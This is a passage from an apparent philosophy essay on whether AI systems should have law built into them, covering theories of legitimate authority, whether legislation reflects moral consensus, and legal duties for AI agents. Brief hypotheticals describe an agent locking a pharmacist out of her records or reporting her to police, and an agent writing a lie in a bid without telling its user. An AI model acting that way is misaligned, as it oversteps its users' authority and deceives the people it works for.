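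Because of the second part, the theory does not justify rule by experts. Even if a committee of medical ethicists wrote a better ban than the legislature would, people would reasonably disagree about which ethicists to appoint, so they could reject the committee's claim to decide for them. The same objection applies to an AI company that hires the ethicists.

The Condorcet jury theorem shows how a vote might beat chance. If 101 people vote on two options, and each independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better one, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will choose it about 2% of the time. Real voters' errors are also not independent, because they watch the same advertisements and listen to the same politicians. Estlund would therefore want evidence, which few countries have, about this legislature's record on questions like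 privacy and about whether some other procedure that qualified people could accept would do better.

### The anarchist denial

Philosophical anarchists deny that citizens have a general duty to obey the law. They can hold this view without wanting to abolish the state or thinking that people may break any law they like.

Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that each person has a duty to decide for herself what is right. On his view, a pharmacist who keeps her list private merely because a legislature told her to has failed in that duty, even though she has done the right thing. Wolff concluded that no state is legitimate, because no state can have a claim to be obeyed merely because it commands. Raz's theory offers the reply that if the pharmacist treats her customers better by deferring to the legislature, insisting on her own judgement seems closer to vanity than to duty.

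A. John Simmons's argument is harder to answer. He accepts that having a state may be morally better than having none, but argues that this justifies states in general and does not explain why the pharmacist owes obedience to the one she lives in. The encyclopedia's entry on authority illustrates the point with Amnesty International, the human rights organisation. Amnesty does good work, and people may even have strong reasons to support it, but it cannot demand payment from someone who never joined. According to Simmons, the state could have a right to obedience only from people who have actually consented, and most citizens have not.

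So Simmons would need to know whether the pharmacist had agreed to be governed. Some philosophers think she agrees by continuing to live in the country. In reply, Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings into a board meeting, proposes a date for the next one and asks for objections. The directors' silence doesn't commit them to anything, because the window washer had no standing to ask. Likewise, a state that treats residence as consent has to show that it had the standing to offer the choice of staying or leaving.

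Estlund suggests instead that a refusal to consent can sometimes be void. In his example, a flight attendant starts directing the rescue after a plane crash, and the rescue will work only if nearly everyone cooperates. A passenger who could help still has a duty to do so, even if he says he never agreed to take orders. This is persuasive about the crash, but it is less clear that ordinary legislation resembles that situation.

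Even if the anarchist argument is correct, the pharmacist still has moral reason to do much of what the ban requires. Selling people's prescriptions without their knowledge is a betrayal whether or not a statute forbids it, so she should usually keep the list private. But she no longer has any duty that exists only because of the statute, such as a duty to obtain a signature where a clear spoken "yes" would have been enough. Similarly, if Simmons is right, developers might still have good reason to build in the parts of the law that forbid serious wrongs. Their reason would be that those parts are right, and the law's legitimacy would add very little to it.

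### What a developer would need

Even if the ban is legitimate, that may mean only that officials are permitted to enforce it. The encyclopedia's entry on authority illustrates this kind of legitimacy with a justified military occupation. The army is permitted to coerce the inhabitants, but they may owe it no obedience and may even be right to try to escape. If the ban had only this kind of legitimacy, the state could fine the pharmacist, but her only reason to comply would be to avoid the fine.

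A legitimate legislature might also have the power to give people new duties, and most theories of authority try to explain this power. In a 2019 book, Arthur Applbaum argues that even this power does not guarantee a duty to obey. He draws on Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who distinguished a right, which puts someone else under a duty, from a power, which lets its holder change someone else's moral or legal position. For example, a legislature could use its power to void the pharmacist's contract with the broker without placing her under any duty.

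On a more modest view, legitimacy might give the legislature only a claim that others should not interfere. For citizens, this can be almost as demanding as a duty to obey, just as a baseball player who ignores the umpire also stops the umpire from doing the job. People outside the game only have to stay off the field.

A developer whose agent only declines to sell the list doesn't need to appeal to the law's legitimacy, just as a shopkeeper doesn't need to when refusing to help a burglar. The developer would need more justification if the agent locked the pharmacist out of her own records or reported her to the police. The agent would then be helping to enforce the law, and the state's liberty to coerce people doesn't automatically extend to its software suppliers.

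To show that developers are required to build in the ban, a defender would have to show that the legislature has the power to create duties and has used it on developers. The imaginary statute forbids people to sell health data, which places a duty on the pharmacist, but it doesn't mention the company that made her agent. Parliament could pass a second statute requiring developers to make agents that refuse such sales, and that statute would have whatever authority the first one had. Without it, a defender has to explain how the pharmacist's duty not to sell records gives developers a reason to design an agent in a certain way, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

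The claim against interference may be enough to support the weaker conclusion that law is preferable to the developer's own values. Writing in 2006 about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane held that a legitimate institution's rules give people reasons to follow them, or at least not to interfere with others' compliance. An agent that finds the broker, negotiates a price and sends the file is helping the pharmacist break her duty. Its developer therefore has a reason to prevent this, even if everyone at the company thinks the ban is silly. The reason is weaker for a company that sells her a spreadsheet she could use to make the same sale, because the spreadsheet contributes much less to it.

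### How far legitimacy reaches

None of these theories makes every law binding regardless of its content. Under Raz's theory, the ban has authority only on matters where obeying it improves people's conduct, and he allowed people to disregard a directive that is clearly wrong. Under Rawls's principle, a statute that violates the essentials of an acceptable constitution is not legitimate. Christiano holds that a democratic assembly loses its authority when it publicly denies some citizens' equality. If parliament amended the ban to stop protecting one religious minority, so that anyone could sell its members' records, the equal votes behind the amendment would not make it binding. How far an AI system should go in judging such cases is part of the question of how it should treat unjust laws.

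Within those limits, philosophers also disagree about how much a legitimate command counts. Raz thought it excludes many of the reasons against obeying. Scott Shapiro discusses a milder view, that a legitimate command is a weighty reason to obey but other duties can outweigh it. O'Keefe and colleagues treat legality as a side constraint on an agent's loyalty, which is close to Raz's model. But they are also open to some legal risk and to agents that don't obey every law, which fits the milder view better.

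Legitimacy is also a relation between an institution and particular people. The encyclopedia's entry on authority distinguishes the obedience that a state's own subjects may owe it from the non-interference that foreigners owe it. On Waldron's and Christiano's view, the pharmacist should accept the result of a vote because she and her fellow citizens counted equally in it. A pharmacist across the border had no vote, and she does not cheat those who did if she disregards the result. The neighbouring country's statute gives her no reason to protect her customers' records, though she may have other excellent reasons to do so.

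A developer may sell the same agent in both countries. In that case, "the law is legitimate" doesn't specify whose law the developer would be building in or who has obligations to it. A developer based in a third country had no more say over the ban than the foreign pharmacist did, and may owe the legislature only non-interference. The developer's customer owes obedience, and the legislature meant to protect the patients on her list.

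## Whether elected legislation expresses a moral consensus

If Waldron and Christiano are right, a law can bind people who voted against it because they had an equal say in making it. Some defenders of building law into AI systems go further and suggest that elected legislation expresses what a society agrees on. If so, a developer who built that legislation into an AI system would be giving it the society's own values, and no faction could complain that another had imposed its views.

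People can "agree" on a law in several ways. Suppose a parliament legalises assisted dying for patients whom two doctors expect to die within six months. The law expresses a moral consensus if nearly every citizen thinks such patients should have this choice. It has only majority support if 55% think so and the other 45% think it is killing. It is a compromise if one side wanted no assisted dying, the other wanted it for anyone in unbearable pain, and hardly anyone thinks six months is the morally right limit. It is a fair settlement if its opponents had an equal chance to argue and vote, lost, and accept that the law stands until parliament changes it, even though they object to it as much as before.

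A law can be a fair settlement, or a compromise that every member of parliament votes for, without expressing a consensus.

### The consensus claim

O'Keefe and colleagues quote Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote in his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Gundy v. United States* (2019) that the framers of the American Constitution wanted every new law to need the approval of "a supermajority of the people's representatives". They add that this ensures new laws are "the product of widespread social consensus", a phrase they also take from Gorsuch.

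The mechanism is plausible. A bill has to pass two houses of Congress, whose members are elected at different times, by different constituencies and for different terms. The president then has to sign it, unless Congress has the votes to override a veto. A faction that wins control of one house or the presidency in a good year will probably not win all three. Gorsuch also cites Alexander Hamilton's argument that the more often people in different situations examine a measure, the less likely it is to result from a shared passion or interest. After more than two centuries of this process, one might expect the statute book to contain mostly rules that a very broad range of Americans can accept.

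But Gorsuch used the two phrases for different purposes. He described the supermajority as a protection for minorities, whose votes Congress would often need. He mentioned widespread social consensus as something law would lack if one person, rather than Congress, could simply declare it. He does say elsewhere in the dissent that Congress must "assemble a social consensus" before it sets policy, so O'Keefe and colleagues do not misrepresent him. But *Gundy* is an awkward case for them to cite, because Gorsuch was objecting to law that had no consensus behind it.

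The case concerned a federal statute that requires sex offenders to register. Congress could not agree on what to do about roughly half a million people convicted before the statute existed, so it let the Attorney General decide. The first Attorney General with this power took no action for six months, and then the Department of Justice required all of them to register. A year later his successor told the states to register some of them. Three years after that, another Attorney General limited the requirement to those who had since committed a new felony. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement over Gorsuch's dissent, so these rules had the force of law. An AI system that read them as a statement of American values would have concluded that those values changed three times in under five years.

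Even a vote in Congress is only an agreement among representatives. In a chamber with 101 districts of 101 voters each, a bill can pass with the support of 51 members who each won with 51 votes, which means that only 2,601 of the 10,201 voters, about a quarter, voted for the members who passed it. A second chamber with different districts makes this less likely, as the framers intended. But representatives can also vote for a bill without agreeing with what is in it.

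### Trading votes

Suppose a country and its parliament divide into three equal blocs. Churchgoers want shops to close on Sundays, farmers want permission to shoot wolves, and health campaigners want a ban on alcohol advertising. Each measure is worth 3 points to the bloc that wants it and minus 1 point to each of the others.

| | Sunday closing | Wolf shooting | Advertising ban | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
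| Churchgoers | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Farmers | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Health campaigners | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |

If parliament votes on the measures separately, each loses by two blocs to one. If a single bill contains all three, every bloc gains 1 point and the bill passes unanimously. An AI system that treated the act as evidence of values might reasonably infer that the whole country wants quiet Sundays, fewer wolves and no beer advertisements, even though two-thirds of the country opposes each of these.

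American farm bills have worked partly in this way. For decades they have combined crop subsidies, which rural members of Congress want, with food aid for poor households, which many urban members want.

A defender of the consensus claim could reply that the package does contain information about values, because each measure does more good than harm by the blocs' own reckoning, 3 points against 2, and trading lets people give way on minor matters in return for what they care about most. But trading can also pass measures that do more harm than good. If each measure took 2 points from each of the other blocs, the churchgoers and the farmers could still pass a bill containing just their two measures. They would gain 1 point each, the health campaigners would lose 4, and the country would be 2 points worse off overall.

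The outcome may also depend on when the bargaining stops. With the original numbers, the churchgoers and farmers would both do better by dropping the advertising ban, since each would gain 2 points instead of 1. The health campaigners would then lose 2, so they could offer the churchgoers a bill with Sunday closing alone, under which the churchgoers would gain 3 and the campaigners would lose only 1. But the farmers and campaigners would both prefer no bill to this one, and everybody would prefer the original package to no bill, so whatever this parliament passes, a majority of its members would have preferred something else.

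### Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

Laws can be similarly misleading even when nobody bargains and every legislator votes sincerely. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed how this happens, and the problem is now known as the discursive dilemma.

A hypothetical bill would make it a crime to walk past a drowning stranger one could easily save. A legislator will support it if she accepts two claims: *p*, that people have a serious duty to help strangers in danger, and *q*, that the state may punish people for neglecting a serious duty. Three blocs of equal size vote as follows.

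| | *p*: there is a duty to help | *q*: the state may punish neglect of duty | The bill (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's views are consistent. The third, for example, thinks the state may punish parents who neglect their children but that nobody owes anything to strangers. Two-thirds of the legislators accept each claim, yet two-thirds reject the bill. An AI system that looked for society's values in the resulting statutes would find no duty to rescue. It might wrongly conclude that people think they owe strangers nothing, or that they object to punishing neglect.

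List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. On connected questions like these, no method of combining people's judgments can accept every consistent set of individual views, count everyone equally, treat every proposition the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent collective view.

This is a problem for Nay, who concedes that law is "not a perfect aggregation of citizen preferences". The concession suggests that a perfect aggregate exists and that law approximates it. In the rescue case, the majority's views are inconsistent, so there is no perfect aggregate for law to approximate.

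Lawyers often try to work out the purpose behind a statute, and AI systems that interpret law will have to do the same. But legislators may have different purposes, and the justices in *Gundy* disagreed about what Congress's purpose was in the registration statute. The statute opened by declaring that it established a "comprehensive" national system. The plurality took this as a sign that Congress wanted people convicted before it passed to register as far as was feasible. Gorsuch replied that "Hopes and dreams are not laws" and that, whatever some members had wanted, Congress had left the matter to the Attorney General.

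Even when nearly everyone supports a law, they may support it for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result but leave open the theory that would justify it. He considers such agreements a strength of law because they let people with incompatible philosophies live under the same rules and let judges decide cases without first settling what justice is.

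They are less helpful to a system that has to extend the rule. The Catholic, the libertarian and the doctor supported a ban on selling health data for three different reasons, and the ban does not mention the records of patients who died long ago. If a broker asked an AI system to help it buy such records, the libertarian would let the heirs sell them like any other property. The Catholic might refuse out of respect for the dead, and the doctor would want to know whether the sale would make living patients more secretive. The system cannot tell from the ban which of them to follow. Yet Nay recommends law for this kind of case, because he wants AI systems to learn from law how to choose well in situations that nobody foresaw.

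### Old statutes and unelected lawmakers

A statute stays in force until it is repealed, even if public opinion changes after the vote, so public law may be less current than Nay suggests in calling it "an up-to-date knowledge base of democratically endorsed values". The hurdles that O'Keefe and colleagues count as evidence of consensus also protect old laws. If passing a law takes a supermajority, so does repealing it, and a determined minority can keep a law in force long after most people have turned against it.

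*Not Lochner!*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes a case in which legislation departed from majority opinion. The Comstock Act of 1873 banned erotica from the American mail, along with information and articles for contraception and abortion, and the states soon passed similar laws. Legislatures failed to reform these obscenity laws even when a majority of Americans opposed them, partly because prosecutions had stigmatised the political speech about sex and reproduction that reformers would have needed. For much of that time, the statutes did not reflect what most Americans thought about contraception.

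The argument that O'Keefe and colleagues make about Congress applies only to statutes, because other law never passed through an elected legislature. Officials write regulations, and in English-speaking countries judges developed most of the basic law of negligence and other civil wrongs. The original Constitution did need broad approval, but from an electorate that excluded women and enslaved people. So the law that O'Keefe and colleagues most want AI agents to obey, which includes constitutional law and basic tort law, was made mostly without the procedure they praise.

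A legislature is free to overturn a judge's rule or an official's regulation, so leaving one in place sometimes means accepting it. But legislators may never have thought about the rule, and those who want to change it face the same hurdles that kept the obscenity laws in place.

Some moral consensus does exist, since nearly everyone thinks that murder, theft and fraud are wrong. But we know this because hardly anyone defends them, and dictatorships forbid them too. Congress's votes to forbid them add very little evidence of that consensus.

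### What studies of public opinion have found

The examples above show how law can differ from what people think, and political scientists have tried to measure how often it does. The best-known attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens had collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes to American national policy. For each proposal, he estimated what share of people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income supported it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. He also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups.

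Gilens and Page used a single statistical model to test how well the preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each predicted policy outcomes, holding the other two constant. Affluent people and interest groups appeared to have substantial influence, and middle-income people almost none. In a later reply to critics on Election Law Blog, they restated their conclusion that less well-off Americans "have essentially no influence over what their government does".

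They also found that even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This is the bigger problem for the consensus claim, because it does not depend on separating the influence of the rich from that of everyone else. If so many widely supported proposals never become law, we can infer little about what people want from the absence of a law.

Critics have mostly attacked the finding about income. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) went back to Gilens's data and counted how often the rich and the middle class disagreed. Washington Monthly's *To Influence Policy You Have to Be More Than Rich* (2016) reported that, by their count, majorities of both groups took the same side on 1,594 proposals, about 90% of the total, and opposite sides on 185. According to the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies,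 Wlezien regards the outcome when the two groups disagree as "a coin flip".

According to Washington Monthly, Gilens objects that this method treats 51% support within a group the same as 75% support. The difference matters because the political system favours the status quo, so a proposal with bare majority support is less likely to succeed. The 90% figure also doesn't show a consensus. If 55% of the rich and 55% of the middle class favour a tax cut, the two groups agree, but 45% of each group oppose it.

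Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that Gilens and Page's model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. The model has this problem because their preferences are almost the same as those of affluent people, with a correlation of 0.94.

In earlier work, Gilens tried to get around this overlap by analyzing only proposals on which the support of two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this restriction creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two sets of data disappears in the combined data.

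An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, among bills the rich like more than the poor do, the government adopts 40% of those with 20% support among the poor and 50% of those with 60% support. Among bills the rich like less than the poor do, it adopts 20% of those with 40% support among the poor and 30% of those with 80% support. Within each set, the government more often adopts bills with more support from the poor. But if we combine the sets and order the bills by support among the poor, the adoption rates are 40%, 20%, 50% and 30%, with no upward trend, so the poor appear to have no influence.

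Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data. He then simulated 1,000 data sets in which the rich and the poor had equal influence (0.164 each) and applied Gilens's method to them. The typical estimates were 0.49 for the rich and −0.01 for the poor, close to the 0.46 and 0.02 that Gilens got from the real data. When applied to men and women, the same method implies that policy does not respond to women's preferences or even runs against them. This is hard to believe, because women are more than half of the country's population and are more likely than men to vote.

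Enns also simulated governments that followed only the rich, and others that followed only the poor. Even after he corrected for the paradox, the analysis detected influence for both groups each time. Their preferences are too similar for these data to show whom policy follows, so Enns does not conclude that rich and poor Americans have equal influence. The data also contain almost no information about billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers might earn in Bakersfield, California.

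When Enns treated the public as a single group, he found that policy did respond to public opinion. The estimated effect was 3.11, compared with 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for interest groups with a mass membership. The difference between the public and business groups could easily be due to chance.

This is fairly encouraging for Nay's view that law records what people think. But responsiveness means only that a change becomes more likely as more people want it. If a rise in support from 40% to 80% increased a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 30%, policy would be responsive, but most bills with 80% support would still fail.

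In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in each American state on 39 policies, in areas including abortion, education, health care and law enforcement, and compared it with state policy. Policy was highly responsive to opinion, but it matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that received a lot of public attention. This should worry anyone who wants to infer values from the whole body of law, because most of it, such as the rules on safety certificates in road-building tenders, receives hardly any public attention.

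Research outside the United States has produced mixed results. Elkjær and Klitgaard's *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* reviews the literature and finds that income groups often agree enough to be represented roughly equally. Where they disagree, the disparities in representation are limited, and party politics explains them better than affluence does. *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, a summary from the Oxford research project WEALTHPOL, covers 25 studies. Most find that policy responds more to people with higher incomes, but some find no difference and a few find that the poor do better. A comparative study by Elkjær and Torben Iversen found that policy mostly followed the preferences of the middle class.

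One of the studies in which the poor did well measured opinion unusually directly. Brunner, Ross and Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the state's poorest and richest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. By contrast, studies by Wouter Schakel in the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen in Norway found large advantages for the affluent, but they followed Gilens's approach, so Enns's criticism also applies to them.

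There is good evidence that law changes with public opinion on issues people notice. But it would be unwise to assume that a majority, let alone nearly everyone, supports a given statute.

### Law as a fair settlement

Defenders of the third premise can give up the consensus claim without weakening their position much. They can say that law binds because it settles disagreement fairly, which is all that Waldron's theory of authority requires. On this view, a law can bind the people who voted against it even if they still disagree with it.

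O'Keefe and colleagues already quote a source that supports this reply. The footnote to their sentence about consensus cites the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who accepts that law will not perfectly reflect citizens' values but adds that "the method of arriving at law is usually legitimate". His claim is about procedure, and it could be true even if every law had passed by a single vote.

The view that legitimacy comes from fair procedure also fits better with the other features of law that O'Keefe and colleagues admire, such as judicial review. Judges who review statutes are not looking for consensus and may overrule one. Enns reports that in 1995, 84% of affluent Americans and 71% of poor ones wanted the president to have a line-item veto, the power to strike single items out of a spending bill. Congress granted it the following year, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998.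 That decision made American law less legitimate if law gets its legitimacy from consensus, but it is much easier to defend if legitimacy comes from a fair procedure with limits on what any majority may do.

Vote trading is also less of a problem on this view. The churchgoers, farmers and health campaigners each used their votes as they saw fit, and all of them gained. The two-bloc bargain that leaves the campaigners 4 points worse off is harder to defend, especially if the same bloc loses every time, because a vote is of little use to someone who is never in the majority.

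Some of the evidence against consensus still matters, because the settlement has to be fair. If Gilens and Page were right, middle-income Americans would have equal votes but hardly any influence, and it would be difficult to tell them that they had lost a fair contest. Enns weakens this charge but does not show that the contest is fair. The third premise, however, is only a comparison between law and the alternatives, and a poor citizen can at least vote for the legislature, even if it may neglect her, while she has no vote for the board of an AI company.

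It is harder to claim that old statutes express a moral consensus. When Congress passed the Comstock Act, the women whose access to contraception it restricted could not vote for Congress. Even if they could have voted, their great-granddaughters would have had no part in the decision. Declining to repeal an old law could count as consent by the living only if a simple majority could repeal it. When repeal takes more than that, the people who like the old law have more than an equal say.

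### What is left for an AI system to learn

If defenders of law give up the claim that it expresses a moral consensus, an AI system can still use law to learn what people must do, but law becomes a much less reliable guide to what they value. This matters a good deal if the system treats law as evidence of people's values, but little if it treats law only as a constraint.

Suppose a shopkeeper in the country with the three blocs uses an AI agent to run her orders. A law-following agent will not open the shop on a Sunday. It needs only the act's requirements to decide this, and the fairness of the procedure explains why the shopkeeper should accept the closure. If she asks whether her customers would mind Sunday deliveries, which the act allows, an agent that had learned its values from the statute book would probably warn her against offending them, even though two-thirds of them never wanted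 the shops to close.

A compromise creates a subtler problem, because the two sides agreed on a rule but on little else. Suppose the law limits assisted dying to patients expected to die within six months, and a family asks a hospital's AI system about it for a patient with a slow degenerative disease, whose doctors expect her to live for three years. If the system treats the six-month rule as a constraint, it will decline to arrange anything. If it looks for a value behind the rule, it may decide that society prizes people's control over their own deaths and look for a way to help her. Or it may decide that society prizes the preservation of life and start to discourage patients who do qualify. Either decision would give one side something it had given up in the compromise.

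Nay would probably accept some of this, since he wants researchers to weight legal texts by how well they express current views. But he dismisses the main alternatives, such as surveys and the judgements of people paid to label ethical situations, because they have no authoritative way of combining people's preferences. Settlement theorists distinguish whether an answer has the authority to end an argument from whether it accurately reports what the people arguing believe, and Nay's objection conflates the two. A developer who wants to know what people think of Sunday trading will learn more from a decent survey than from an act of parliament. Nay calls law "the most legitimate computational comprehension of societal values available", but law may well be legitimate without capturing those values very well.

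A better argument for treating legislation as evidence of a moral consensus is that laws have to be enforced. Answering a survey takes little effort, whereas a law commits a society to policing a rule and punishing people who break it. A society that keeps doing this probably cares about the rule. Some laws are therefore much better evidence than others. If fifty state legislatures have separately passed a prohibition, and prosecutors enforce it year after year, it is unlikely to be a by-product of a political bargain over an unrelated issue. Laws against fraud easily meet this standard.

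This objection also weakens only the part of Nay's approach that relies on public law. An AI system can still learn from contract cases how people express their wishes, because this doesn't require the public to agree about anything.

Treating statutes as evidence of values might also change how people make them. Nay expects that taking part in politics to improve the law would "take on even more meaning" if law informed powerful AI systems. It would, but lobbying would also matter more. If a Sunday closing law led every AI system in the country to treat Sunday as sacred, the churchgoers who bargained for the law would have influenced those systems as well as closing the shops.

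Treating law only as a constraint doesn't completely remove the problem. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law-following agent needs some understanding of a community's moral standards to work out what the law requires. If statutes are a poor guide to those standards, the agent must look elsewhere or try to predict what a court would decide. Predicting the court's decision fits better with the idea of law as a settlement, because courts are part of the procedure for settling disputes. The agent can then tell the shopkeeper that a court would probably fine her for opening on Sunday, without claiming that her neighbours would disapprove.

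## Whether authority over people extends to the design of machines

The fourth premise of the argument from legitimacy is that law keeps its legitimacy when it is built into a machine's design instead of being addressed to people. Defenders seldom argue for this premise separately. Yet a parliament that forbids a pharmacist to sell her customers' records has not told anyone how to build her computer. Existing law gives defenders little support, because it does not yet treat machines as capable of obeying.

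### Duties for something that is not a person

The manager of the paving firm has a duty under the law of fraud not to lie in a bid, but his AI agent has no legal duties, so it breaks none if it writes the lie without telling him. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. His "Law-Grounding Problem" is that a law-following agent has to sort its possible actions into legal and illegal ones, but courts generally can't judge the legality of what something does unless the law recognises it as an actor.

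The gap is an old feature of law. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that legal systems control companies and governments through the people who act for them, and protect animals by placing duties on people. Courts once put animals on trial, but in 2014 a New York appeals court treated it as obvious that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.

One way round the problem is what O'Keefe calls the fictive approach, which treats an AI agent as breaking the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. Lawyers already reason this way about the King of England, whose actions they can call unlawful even though he may be immune from prosecution. Legislators have tried it too. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered certain harmful conduct by AI models that would be a crime "if committed by a human". A Rhode Island bill would have made some developers liable for harm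 if an adult of sound mind who acted as their model did would have committed a tort or a crime.

O'Keefe prefers what he calls the actual approach, from the 2025 article, in which the law would impose duties on AI agents themselves without necessarily giving them rights. Young children have rights and few duties, and O'Keefe and colleagues think duties without rights are equally coherent. They write that we blame the stabber and not the knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They acknowledge that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, and they do not offer it as a model.

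O'Keefe's reasons for preferring real duties are mostly practical. An agent is harder to compare with a human once it can copy itself, talk to hundreds of people at once and erase its own memory. The fiction also could not support a law written only for AI systems, since no human could break it. And the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs applies only if the employee has committed one. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the consequences of the gap with the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but an AI warden is not a "person" under the relevant civil rights statute, so in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits the prisoner might get nothing.

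Many crimes also require a guilty mind, which an AI agent may not have. This matters less if the aim is to prevent harm rather than assign blame. An agent that never makes false statements to get other people's money complies with fraud law, whether or not it can intend to deceive.

More than forty scholars discussed the idea in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that some participants worried that giving duties to AI systems would draw attention away from the companies that make them. Others thought duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a court could hardly decide fairly whether an agent had broken the law if the agent had no right to a lawyer or an appeal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues concede the second point but hold that agents might still need far fewer rights than people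 have.

Neither approach gives an AI agent the kind of reason to obey that theories of legitimacy describe. The agent had no vote, so it cannot cheat other voters by ignoring the result, and Raz's theory applies only to someone who already has reasons that an authority could help them act on. If a statute's authority extends to the agent's design, it must be because of how the design affects people. Under the actual approach, a legislature extends the rule by passing a new law, whereas under the fictive approach, a developer can extend it alone by applying a rule that parliament made for drivers or bidders to a product.

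### A fine of 200

That decision is not trivial, because some rules change a great deal when they move from a statute book into a machine. Suppose a country fines drivers 200 for speeding, and its police catch one speeding trip in a hundred. Speeding then costs an average of 2 per trip. A commuter who is running late may decide that saving five minutes is worth that much. A man whose wife is in labour will hardly think about the fine, and if the police stop him, they may let him go, or a court may cancel the fine when it hears why he was speeding.

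If cameras caught every speeding trip, the average cost of such a trip would rise from 2 to 200 without any change in the law, and parliament would have to cut the fine to 2 to restore the old average. The man could still drive fast to the hospital and explain himself later. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) uses nearly the same case to show that courts, unlike speed cameras, can take an explanation into account.

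Finally, suppose the car cannot exceed the limit. The size of the fine no longer matters, because the man cannot choose to speed and pay it. No court will consider his reasons for wanting to speed either, since he has committed no offence.

The average cost does not fully explain how drivers behave, because people do not always treat a fine as a price. Many drivers would keep to the limit even at 2 per trip because they think they should. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they took the fine as the price of permission. Still, the speeding example shows that the limit was only one part of what parliament enacted, along with a fine of a certain size, a police force too small to catch everyone, and judges who could make exceptions.

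The main objection to the fourth premise is that legislators vote for a rule with some idea of how officials will apply it, so a developer who builds in the rule alone is building in something they never voted for. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt some rules because they are easy to draft and administer, without expecting anyone to enforce them in full. Loose enforcement may even have been part of a compromise. If one party wanted a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour and the other wanted 110, they might have settled on 100 because everyone knew the police ignored anything below 108. A car that stops accelerating at exactly 100 would then impose the strict limit the first party wanted, even though parliament never agreed to it.

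Some evidence suggests that people care about this slack. The workshop proceedings note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Custers describes a campaign to ban traffic cameras throughout Iowa, in which some people argued that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with offences. He also reports that the Dutch authorities recorded about 7.8 million traffic offences in 2020, in a country of about 17 million people. The workshop proceedings also describe research on what would happen if automated monitoring of the whole internet replaced today's selective enforcement of European data protection law. Rules that regulators rarely enforce would begin to have real effects, including some that legislators never intended.

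But legislators do not always intend enforcement to be incomplete. Police catch only some fraudsters because investigations are expensive, and no legislator voted for the fraud statute on the understanding that most frauds would succeed. Stanford CIS (2010), a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, raises a similar doubt about the whole literature on perfect enforcement by asking whether we would really decline to make murder impossible if we could. The objection is therefore strong for speed limits and paperwork but weak for the core of criminal law, which O'Keefe and colleagues most want agents to follow.

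### Rules that nobody can break

Legal scholars were worrying about rules that people cannot break long before language models. Rich (2013) cites Danny Rosenthal's term "digital preemption" for programming a device, such as a phone, so that nobody can use it to break the law. Custers calls a broader version "technoregulation", and his examples include speed bumps and software that stops drones from flying near airports. Roger Brownsword, in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), calls it "technological management", which controls a risk by making certain actions impossible or by removing people from the activity altogether, as driverless cars would.

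Brownsword's later article, *Law, technology, and society*, distinguishes technological management from regulation by rules. A rule is a normative signal that tells people what they ought to do, whereas technological management is non-normative because it only changes what they can do. A driver who thinks a "No entry" sign foolish can drive past it, but a concrete block prevents entry without addressing anyone. Lucy's *The Death of Law* argues that if technological management replaces rules, we will lose the distinctive way in which modern law judges the people it addresses. Ződi and Bódig, in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, think this picture is exaggerated and expect the practical difficulty to be balancing several ways of controlling behaviour.

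In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that we might lose two "accidental virtues" of law, which are moral benefits that result from some practical limitation. He gives insurance as an example of such a virtue. As long as nobody can predict who will fall ill, lucky people have to subsidise unlucky ones, which is fairly just. Once genetic tests can predict it, insurers can cover only the lucky, and a society that wants the old fairness has to create it deliberately.

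Lazar thinks law has two accidental virtues, publicity and resistibility. A government that cannot watch everybody needs most people to comply voluntarily, which they can't do unless they know the law. The government therefore has to publish its laws, which also lets people criticise them. And because people can break a law, they can resist it openly and invite others to join them. Lazar imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis, whose rulers have made every forbidden act impossible by design. The rulers don't need to tell anyone the rules, and the inhabitants can resist only in ways the rulers allow.

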